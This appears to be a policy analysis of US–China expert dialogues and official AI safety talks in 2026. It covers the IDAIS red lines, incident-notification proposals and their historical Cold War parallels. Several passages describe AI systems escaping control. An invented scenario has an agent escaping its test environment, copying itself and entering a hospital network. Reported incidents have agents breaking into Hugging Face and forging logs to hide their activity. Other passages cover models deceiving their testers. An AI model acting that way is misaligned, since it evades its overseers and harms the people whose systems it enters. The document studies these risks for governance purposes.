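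Access was far better on the Soviet side. Velikhov advised Gorbachev, while Cochran's group was trying to change a policy that the White House was determined to keep. The project happened when it did because of the Soviet moratorium, as Moscow needed evidence that it was serious. Cochran and Velikhov later led the Black Sea Experiment, according to Jeffrey Hughes's interview with Cochran in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*. The experiment allowed American scientists to measure radiation from a nuclear warhead on a Soviet warship in 1989.

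### How much credit scholars give the scientists

Scholars disagree about how much such episodes mattered. Kraft and colleagues cite a distinction between transnational groups' direct and indirect influence on government policy. The black boxes are a clear case of direct influence, because the Soviet delegation proposed at Geneva what scientists had proposed in London. In the ABM case, the influence was mostly indirect. The supposed effect is a gradual change in what specialists believed, and no one has found a meeting at which a Soviet scientist heard an argument that his government adopted the next month.

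In 1992, Emanuel Adler made the best-known argument for a large effect, in the same journal issue that Haas introduced. He claimed that a community of American strategists and scientists developed the idea of arms control, convinced their own government of it, and then helped spread it to the Soviet Union. His main example was the ABM Treaty. In his account, the idea reached the Soviets by several routes, including Pugwash, Doty's group and official American statements. Adler can explain why the treaty reflected American reasoning so closely, but he has more difficulty showing that Soviet leaders accepted this reasoning rather than finding it convenient.

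Matthew Evangelista looks more closely at the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces*. He argues that foreign scientists gave reform-minded colleagues in Moscow information and arguments to use against the military and its suppliers. ISSF singles out one of his archival sources as particularly valuable, a report in which Millionshchikov tried to justify continued government support for the Soviet Pugwash group. The report is a rare record of what a Soviet participant told his superiors, but Millionshchikov had reason to emphasise what the meetings had achieved because he was asking for money.

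Bernd Kubbig (1998) makes a more modest claim, describing the Pugwash scientists as "icebreakers" during the Cold War and the Vietnam War. That role is valuable because officials can hardly agree on anything without contact, but it leaves the content of an agreement to others. The description fits the December 1967 meeting well. The Americans went to Moscow during the Vietnam War hoping mainly to bring the Soviets to official talks, which did not begin for almost two more years.

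The evidence makes it difficult to choose between these accounts. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Pugwash also credited itself, in a 1976 newsletter, with contributing to the test ban, the ABM Treaty, the wider talks on strategic weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention. But it conceded in the same article that it had made "only little progress" in reducing the danger of nuclear war.

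Evangelista's explanation of when scientists succeed helps explain why the cases differ. In the centralised Soviet system, outsiders had few ways to reach decision-makers, but a leader who accepted their idea could act on it quickly. American scientists could approach many more people, but a president who agreed with them still had to deal with Congress, the military and the weapons laboratories. In 1963 Kennedy wanted a complete test ban but could not count on the votes for it. In 1986 Gorbachev could let American scientists into Kazakhstan within weeks, but Reagan did not have to stop testing, whatever they measured there.

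## The proposals AI expert dialogues hold ready

Chinese and Western AI experts have written much more than the six scientists who proposed sealed seismic stations in 1962. Besides signing the five IDAIS statements, experts on both sides have separately proposed similar ideas for incident warnings, testing and nuclear weapons. But an official who wanted to adopt one of these proposals after a shock would still have to set most of the numbers, as the American and Soviet governments did with the stations.

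A proposal is more ready if it has a specific text, authors from both sides, an official sponsor and a way to check compliance, and if officials could use it within weeks. An official sponsor is a government that has publicly taken up the idea; praise from a minister is not enough. Officials could not use a proposal within weeks if it first needed a new law, a new institution or a research breakthrough.

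### The IDAIS statements

CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre, reported in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* that the scientists at the first IDAIS meeting, in 2023, wanted governments to be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line. They also wanted developers to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced models would not cross one. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of five red lines. The table takes them from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and adds a question a regulator would have to settle about each.

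| Red line | What the scientists would forbid | What a regulator would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Whether one general approval at the start of a project is enough |
| Power seeking | Actions by a system that unduly increase its power and influence | What "unduly" means |
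| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Whether to compare it with an internet search or with an expert's help |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | How often is "consistently" |

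Zhipu AI's planned "fully self-training" model could cross the first line, depending on how much human approval and assistance the company keeps in the process. Its founder, Zhang Peng, signed the list, but the signatories set no minimum for either.

A World Economic Forum article (2025) that builds on the Beijing list separates harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by AI systems. The two need different checks. Testers can check for misuse by asking a model for help with a pathogen and judging the answer, but a model that could consistently deceive its testers might well pass their tests for deception.

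To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted each government to register models and training runs above a set size or capability. Countries would adopt similar rules, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of those rules. The US and Chinese governments would both have to accept the auditors' findings. The scientists also wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. According to International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Chinese officials who heard the proposals "expressed enthusiasm", though this did not amount to sponsoring them.

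The Venice meeting six months later led to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which proposes measures in three parts. For emergency preparedness, each country would give an authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would help these authorities agree on model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs that set off an agreed response.

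For safety assurance, governments would set early-warning thresholds short of each red line. If the red line were a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold might be a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work as well as someone with a doctorate. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the design is safe, and governments could forbid further training until independent experts approved it. By April 2026 the IDAIS scientists judged that leading models already outperformed people with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting, so the threshold in this example would now cover models in everyday use.

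In the last part of the package, independent funds would pay for research on ways to verify a developer's claims, and eventually another government's, without exposing secrets. The methods might include outside audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips.

The published wording of the Venice statement varies. In the version Gardels printed, the funds should eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development, and a safety case should demonstrate a low probability of harm. The IDAIS text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has "a significant fraction" and "a quantitative analysis" instead. Anyone drafting an agreement would need to know which version the signatories meant.

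The Shanghai statement of July 2025 concerned deception. It described cases in which AI systems had undermined their developers' attempts to control them, and called on developers to look for such behaviour before and after release. It also proposed work on systems designed to be safe from the start, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The call for verifiable red lines improved on the Beijing list, but verification relied on methods that the Venice signatories had wanted funds to develop.

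In London in April 2026, the scientists focused on how criminals and terrorists might use AI. They expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Their recommendations, which Tsinghua AIR reprints in English and Chinese, are the most practical that IDAIS has produced. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and would put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Trusted defenders would get early access to a model so they could repair weaknesses first. On biology, the scientists wanted governments to require screening by anyone who makes DNA to order, and developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous material about pathogens from their training data.

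The scientists thought delays were especially important for open-weight models. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so the rule would probably constrain Chinese companies more than American ones, yet the Chinese signatories accepted it. They did not have to hide this, since their employer, Tsinghua University, publicised the result in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

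The English text defines "non-state actors" as individuals and non-governmental groups with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese text defines them as people acting without a government's authorisation. A criminal gang that hacks on a government's behalf would fit the English definition but arguably not the Chinese one. The stated stakes also differ, with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The mismatch in figures is presumably a slip, but the difference in definitions could matter a great deal in an agreement to keep hacking tools out of the wrong hands.

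### Ideas that each side has proposed separately

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua wants the two governments to have a way to communicate about AI incidents, partly because one could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wants incident reporting to be reciprocal, according to aisafetychina. The Venice signatories had also proposed incident reports, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed on an incident channel. For such a channel to work, each government has to name an office to send and receive notices, agree with the other on what to report, and get its companies to inform that office promptly.

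Xiao and Cai also favour exchanging methods for testing models, as Sheehan and other Americans do. Testers from both countries would have to meet regularly and explain how they measure dangerous abilities. Guest and Williams suggest that these testers could safely share technical details of tests for abilities that would help a misaligned system evade oversight. Some of the necessary contacts already exist. The Singapore AI Safety Institute names people from Huawei, Fudan and Japan's safety institute as contributors to its 2026 research priorities.

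Companies find it harder to let a rival test their models than to compare methods. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If two companies in the same country could not reach an agreement, an American and a Chinese company would probably find it even harder.

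Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would build on the 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He wants other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to join it. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so he also wants China and the United States to agree which uses are unacceptable. British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration*, a 2026 appeal on AI and nuclear weapons, goes further and calls on governments to give leaders more time to decide and to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command systems.

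Both governments have at least named weapons-related misuse as a problem. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned official talks were meant to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative already supported joint action against misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. The London recommendations are the most detailed account of what such action would require.

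### How ready each proposal is

The grades below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them up or down a step.

| Proposal | Specific text | Authors from both sides | Official sponsor | Way to check compliance | Usable within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Venice package | Partly | Yes | No | No | Contingency planning only |
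| Shanghai statement | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident notification | Partly | Yes, separately | Both governments | Partly | Yes |
| Exchange of testing methods | Partly | Yes, separately | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wider human control over nuclear use | Only the 2024 sentence | Yes, separately | Both, for the 2024 sentence | No | Only to reaffirm it |
| Limits on weapons-related misuse | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Shared warnings only |

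Every proposal has support from experts on both sides, but few have a sponsor. General encouragement is easier to find, especially in China. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American non-profit that favours strict international limits on AI, quotes Premier Li Qiang calling in July 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". A Chinese official who takes up a proposal can cite such a remark. But Li did not endorse any IDAIS text, and the framework he had in mind may be quite different from what the experts propose.

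Compliance is easiest to check when one side can repeat the other's work, such as tests of open-weight models. But neither government will let the other inspect the computers in its nuclear command system, so a promise to keep humans in charge of those computers depends on each side's own interest in keeping it.

Modest proposals get better grades partly because they require less. An exchange of testing methods is easy to start, but it would not stop a company that had decided not to test.

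### What an incident notice might contain

None of these proposals includes a complete notice, so the following case is invented. A company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent that manages servers. Its engineers discover that the agent has escaped from the test environment, copied itself to rented computers and entered the network of a hospital group in Ohio. They delete the copies they can find, but two are missing.

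The trigger for a notice has to be something an engineer can recognise quickly, and "loss of control" is too vague. A better rule would require a notice if an AI system, acting without its operator's instructions, has entered computers in the other country. It would also require one if the system has spread beyond the operator's own computers and the operator cannot confirm within six hours that every copy has stopped. The Hangzhou case meets both conditions, but a chatbot that gives a customer false information would not require a notice.

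The company reports to a duty office in Beijing, which sends the notice to its counterpart in Washington. If the company wrote to Washington directly, American officials would not know whether the Chinese government was aware of the problem.

The notice gives the time of discovery, describes what the agent did and states that nobody ordered the intrusion. It lists the internet addresses the agent is using, so that American defenders can block them, and names someone to call. It leaves out the model's design and perhaps the company's name. The hardest item is the software flaw that let the agent into the hospital network. The Americans need to know about it to protect other hospitals, but until it is repaired, it could also be used for attacks. The two governments might agree in advance to tell the software's maker first.

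American officials may suspect that the notice is cover for a real attack. They can partly check the notice by seeing whether the traffic comes from the listed addresses and stops when Beijing reports that the agent is under control. They can also detect some incidents that Beijing fails to report, since an intrusion into an American network may leave traces there. They would have no such evidence of an accident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory.

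False alarms will outnumber real incidents even if both offices are careful. Suppose companies in one country report 1,000 strange events a year, of which five are real incidents. An office that recognises four of the five and wrongly passes on 2 per cent of the other 995 will send 24 notices, about 20 of them mistaken. The rules therefore have to ensure that a mistaken notice does little harm. The sender could mark its first notice as provisional and confirm or withdraw it within 24 hours, and neither side would publicise a withdrawn notice or treat it as an admission of fault.

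The two offices could also exchange a monthly test message to check that someone still answers. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### Common ground on paper and in negotiation

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement in documents written mainly for domestic readers. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers but not international declarations. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or method of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap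 on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

They found strong overlap on only four topics. Both countries want users to know more about the AI systems they deal with, want those systems to be reliable, see AI as a tool for improving safety, and favour consulting a range of interested parties. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, testing, outside audits and registration of models. It was weak on privacy, liability and information disclosure, and the weak overlap on disclosure may make an incident notice harder to draft.

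The label "moderate" can hide differences in approach. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, but classed such help as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents focused instead on how much a model would add to someone's ability to make a weapon. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but removed the reference from a later version.

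Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different topics for different channels. Governments should discuss tests for AI abilities that affect national security and ways to keep dangerous models from non-state groups. Standards bodies should discuss the reliability of commercial products, and industry groups should discuss labelling AI-generated content. Scientists' dialogues such as IDAIS should discuss using AI to make AI safer. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so the advice comes partly from someone involved in these dialogues.

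The study is partly out of date because it relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch. The researchers did not statistically measure how consistently they had coded the documents, and they acknowledge that agreement between documents does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

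Kimmel's poll of thirteen experienced people is a better guide to which proposals might survive actual talks. They scored twelve topics, some of which he took from Siddiqui and colleagues, from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. The former officials gave two topics a better than even chance. One was nuclear risk, which was already the subject of an agreement, so the only new one was repairing open-source software.

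Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility with value: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats from AI models; biosecurity controls on those models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. These topics are similar to those Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended for governments and those the IDAIS scientists chose in London.

With only seven former officials, the poll is too small to support fine distinctions. If Kimmel averaged the scores, one official changing a rating from 2 to 4 would have raised the average by almost 0.3 points, perhaps enough to move a topic across the line. All seven were American, so their scores are guesses about what Beijing would accept.

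### Binding limits or parallel practice

The IDAIS scientists want rules that governments enforce. Others would go further. Kimmel describes one such proposal, Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He doubts that China would agree. Beijing is behind in nuclear weapons and is building up its arsenal instead of negotiating limits. He expects it to treat AI the same way and to suspect that such a deal is a disguised attempt to contain China. He also points to the two governments' 2015 promise not to hack for commercial secrets to gain a competitive advantage. Whether hacking broke that promise depended on the government's intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge that.

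Sheehan, who favours "AI safety in parallel", treats binding agreements as a bonus. He argues that without regular exchanges, leaders in each country will assume the other is racing ahead without safeguards. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models.

Some parallel action is already under way without a treaty requiring it. In July 2025, Chinese institutions issued a new framework of company safety commitments, which expanded an earlier version to cover international cooperation and the risks of frontier AI, according to Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity news site.

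Not all Chinese experts agree with the IDAIS signatories. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow topics where interests overlap. Cai is willing to accept reciprocal limits, but warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. She might therefore object to the London proposal to delay open-weight releases, depending on who decided when a delay was justified.

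Much of the disagreement is about whether each country's own interest is enough to make it careful. Suppose a country loses 5 units of commercial and military advantage by testing a model for two extra months. If the delay also prevents 8 units of expected damage to that country, it will test whatever its rival does, and the most useful thing the rival can offer is a better test. But if each country's delay prevents only 3 units of damage to itself and 4 to its rival, neither will delay alone, because 3 is less than 5. If both delayed, each would lose 5 units of advantage but avoid 7 units of damage. Better tests might reduce the loss, but otherwise both countries need an agreement that each expects the other to keep.

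Terrorist use of AI probably resembles the first case, since either country could be the target. A race to automate AI research may resemble the second. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work, a request it calls "vague". Sheehan concedes that parallel action might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. But a binding limit would require each government to detect cheating inside the other's data centres, and the Venice signatories were still asking for money to work out how.

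## What the expert networks carried after the AI shocks of 2026

In September 2026, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Experts in both countries had proposed a hotline for such warnings months earlier. If today's expert networks carried any idea to their countries' leaders after a shock, it was probably this one. But no official has publicly credited them with it, and the governments had their own reasons to want a hotline.

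### Mythos and the May summit

After 7 April, when Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public, governments could no longer treat AI models that break into computer networks as a problem for later. Other developers were bound to build similar models. By September Chinese firms had unveiled what they called Mythos-like products, Chen reported for Reuters, and Washington worried that a future Chinese model would match Mythos at cyberattacks.

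Experts responded quickly, partly by luck. The fifth IDAIS meeting opened in London ten days after the announcement, and its organisers must have chosen the date well before. The scientists recommended early access for trusted defenders, which Anthropic was already providing through Project Glasswing. Steven Kelly and two other American specialists visited China the same month.

In mid-May Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI. Mythos probably helped, because it made it easier to picture the misuse by non-state actors that worried Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But both presidents also wanted to show that relations were improving, and a promise to talk required little of them. The talks started four months later. In the meantime, Washington cut off foreigners' access to Mythos and then partly restored it.

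### Break-ins by AI agents

In late August, OpenAI and outside researchers reported that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July and forged logs to hide their activity. On 4 September, Reuters reported that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI has also disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

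Mythos had raised the fear that criminals or spies would use AI to attack computers. In the summer incidents, the agents apparently attacked computers without orders, which is much closer to what the IDAIS scientists mean by loss of control. Chen quotes Samm Sacks, who had joined several dialogues in China that summer, calling this a tipping point at which unmonitored agents could do massive damage in either country.

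All of these agents came from an American company, and none of the known victims was Chinese. If the two governments had to notify each other only when a system entered the other country's computers, none of these incidents would have required notice. A rule covering any system that escapes its operator would have included them, but American officials might not want to tell Beijing about an accident that had not affected China. The operator also has to notice the accident first, and Chen warns that groups of agents could act for months before any human detects them.

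The Track 1.5 dialogue that includes the Asia Society met in Beijing on 25 August. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, took part and wrote on social media that the two sides had discussed AI guardrails. Chinese government agencies therefore heard outsiders discuss the subject about three and a half weeks before the official talks began. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a telephone line to a ban on certain models.

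### From New York to the White House

By mid-September, worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Chinese officials wanted the AI talks to be one of the summit's main achievements. Chen's sources expected Bessent to lead for the Americans. They expected Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart, to lead for China, or possibly Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates AI policy.

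American and Chinese officials met in New York the weekend before the summit, during trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent concentrated on setting up the channel. The officials also discussed sharing information about AI risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

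The UN scientific panel published its assessment of the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, just after that weekend. Advisers could still have used it to brief the two presidents, but it came too late to have given the Americans the idea for an alert system.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. A few hours later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Kelly had discussed loss of control with Chinese officials and experts in April, but even he apparently did not know that the two governments were about to announce an agreement.

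China announced the same two measures the next day in slightly different words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Washington said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Beijing's English text uses the term AI throughout. This difference is harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general, but it could cause an argument if a Chinese official claimed that an accident involving an ordinary model was not a "super intelligence" incident.

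### The exchange due by November

In October the Chinese foreign ministry would not give a date for the Dialogue's first meeting. When a reporter asked on 8 October whether senior officials would attend, the spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge, according to the financial news service Wallstreetcn. The foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, so her answer suggests that responsibility has moved to another part of the government, perhaps to trade officials.

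The State Department was not in charge either. According to IANS' *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters on 10 November that he knew of conversations with the Chinese "at a technical level". He said each side had heard the other's perspective but there was nothing to announce, and he did not name any participants. If officials had such conversations in October, Washington could argue that they met its own deadline of "by November".

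Bessent was more specific the same day in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the Dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, which had been public since September.

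Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that the two of them "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

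By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the Dialogue or named anyone who attended one. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, or officials may have met quietly. Either way, there is no public sign that AI scientists or testing specialists took part. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

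Shenzhen did produce one new understanding. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the new commitment in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, and then that no "major" military operation should start without a human. A ship's gun that automatically aims at incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second.

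The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but not military operations. Biden's officials had spent more than a year negotiating one sentence about nuclear weapons, but Bessent announced the broader commitment in a television interview. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

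### Where the incident channel came from

An idea's route from an unofficial meeting into policy is *documented* if an official says where the idea came from or a contemporary record shows it. Sarah Beran gave such evidence when she described how Biden's staff used Track II dialogues to try out ideas for restoring military talks. Influence is *plausible* if experts proposed an idea, could reach officials, and saw the idea adopted soon afterwards. Otherwise, the resemblance between the proposal and the policy may be a *coincidence*, especially if the idea is obvious.

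Several experts had proposed something like the incident channel, including the Venice signatories in 2024 and Xiao Qian, Cai Cuihong and Kwan Yee Ng by May 2026. On 4 September, two weeks before the New York talks, Sacks told Reuters that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point.

Some of these people also had ways to reach officials. Xiao helps run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, whose participants include former American officials. Craig Mundie reportedly carried Washington's proposals to Chinese counterparts that month, but no public evidence shows that he passed on any idea from his own dialogue.

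Sacks's remark is also weaker evidence than it seems, because officials had already been preparing the talks for weeks when she made it. An expert in regular contact with them may have heard what they were considering. Recommending a measure that officials have already chosen can help build support for it, but does not show where the idea came from.

The table applies the same test to the other results of 2026.

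| Result | Who had proposed it earlier | Link to officials | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks | Many Track II participants | The governments had held talks in 2024 | Probably no expert prompting needed |
| Incident channel | Venice signatories, Xiao, Cai, Ng | Possible routes through former officials and Mundie | Plausible influence |
| Exchange of testing practice | Xiao, Cai, Sheehan, Singer | Bessent announced it to an organisation that runs Track II talks | Plausible influence |
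| Humans involved in military decisions | Experts in several security dialogues | The presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Probably an extension of official policy |

None of the four is a documented transfer from the experts to the governments. The exchange of testing practice most closely resembles what the experts proposed. Experts on both sides had asked for it specifically, and it is a less obvious idea than a hotline. Bessent's audience also suggests a link, since the National Committee's own Track II dialogue had discussed loss of control a year earlier. But a treasury secretary gives many speeches, and the committee was a natural place for one about China. The exchange of testing practice is so far only an American expectation, and EconoTimes reports that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list it.

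### The case that officials needed no prompting

Leaders have long responded to frightening technology by setting up a hotline. Washington and Moscow opened one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for problems with cybercrime investigations. Any official who had worked on US relations with Moscow or Beijing could have suggested one for AI without having heard of Xiao or Ng.

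The rest of the September summit supports this explanation. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They seem to have wanted better emergency contact in general, not only for AI. Both needed a result from the summit, and a communication line is one of the easiest results to agree on because it doesn't restrict either country's companies or armed forces.

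Bessent also seems not to have followed the experts' advice. As treasury secretary, he already had a working relationship with Chinese trade officials, and he added AI to their agenda. Few of the experts would have recommended this. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, wanted to keep technical exchanges separate from bargaining. If he had followed the experts' advice, he would probably have given AI its own forum from the start.

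The sealed seismic stations of 1962 were unusual enough that their Pugwash origin was easy to recognise. The incident channel has no such distinctive feature. Ng's proposal would look like a probable source if the governments had agreed, for example, that a notice would not count as an admission of fault, but they have published nothing so specific.

Still, the experts could have made Beijing readier to accept a hotline even if American officials thought of it themselves. Chinese officials might easily have seen an American alert system as a way to collect information about Chinese companies, but Xiao, Cai and Ng had already made the case from inside China for incident reporting. The Chinese government agreed within a week of the New York talks, far faster than in the negotiations over nuclear weapons, though governments can also agree quickly when they leave the details for later.

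On present evidence, the experts probably made the channel easier to accept but did not start it. An account from someone who prepared the New York talks could show that the experts played a larger or smaller role.

### What the leaders left out

The two governments adopted none of the limits on AI systems that the IDAIS scientists had recommended. They did not agree on safety cases, international audits, or red lines for self-copying, deception or weapons development. They also did not set a level of hacking ability at which a developer must delay a release, or announce any joint work on verification.

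In early September, Washington and Beijing signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 agreement that discourages countries from writing rules specifically for AI. Chen calls it a rare case of the two agreeing on technology. The IDAIS statements call for binding rules, which both governments had just publicly advised other countries against.

The two governments had different reasons. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance, he said he "won't allow" strong regulation meant to control the technology. China regulates AI at home, and its internet regulator had publicly warned in late August about extreme risks of losing control. But a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that week that any limits on the most advanced AI should apply equally to Chinese and American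 models. The scientists' proposal to delay open-weight releases would have restricted mainly Chinese companies.

Competition over chips also continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. That may be true of a promise to keep humans involved, which requires neither side to give up much, but the same claim would be harder to make about a limit on how powerful a model may become.

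Neither the incident channel nor the Dialogue stops anyone from doing anything, whereas the partial test ban treaty of 1963 stopped some tests. A defender of the IDAIS scientists could still reply that leaders often adopt the easiest item on a list first. Pugwash scientists wanted a complete test ban in 1962, and that was also too much for their governments.

### Calls that went unanswered

American officials have repeatedly tried to reach China in an emergency and failed. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to get an answer from Beijing. The two militaries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but China did not answer an American call during the 2023 balloon incident. Its defence ministry said afterwards that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talking.

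This explanation, like China's suspension of military talks in 2022, suggests that Beijing sees contact partly as something to grant or withhold depending on the state of relations. Many Americans see a hotline as a safety device, needed most when relations are bad. Chinese strategists have long objected that such devices may encourage American forces to take risks near China, because those forces expect a phone call to limit the consequences.

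The line between Washington and Moscow worked better. Operators tested it constantly, and Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin used it to explain their intentions during the 1967 Middle East war. Both had a clear reason to answer, since each could mistake the other's fleet movements for preparations to attack.

An AI channel may do better than the military telephone for a similar reason. The military calls mostly concerned American ships, aircraft or missiles near China or a Chinese object over America, so answering meant discussing an accusation. If an American company lost control of an agent that was spreading through Chinese hospitals, Beijing would want the information immediately. But if American officials suspected an attack, traced the intrusion to China and called to ask whether it was an accident, their Chinese counterparts might again see an accusation and not answer.

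Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger a call and what each side would tell the other. The American proposal in New York covered only threats to national security. That leaves each government to decide whether an accident at one of its own companies threatens the other country, and each has a strong incentive to decide that it does not.

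Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to a notice. According to EconoTimes, he worries that one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. The Cold War line connected leaders who both knew what a missile launch meant. An AI notice might instead describe several hundred agents that forge their own logs, and a president would need specialists to explain whether the sender could be telling the truth.

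The governments have not announced who those specialists will be. In the United States, CAISI's testers have the most relevant knowledge, but the Treasury has led the talks. China could draw on the Shanghai AI Laboratory or its internet regulator, which handle different parts of the problem. The members of the unofficial dialogues know one another and could help the two offices agree on terms before an accident, as the Brookings–Tsinghua group did with its glossary. Neither government has publicly asked them to.
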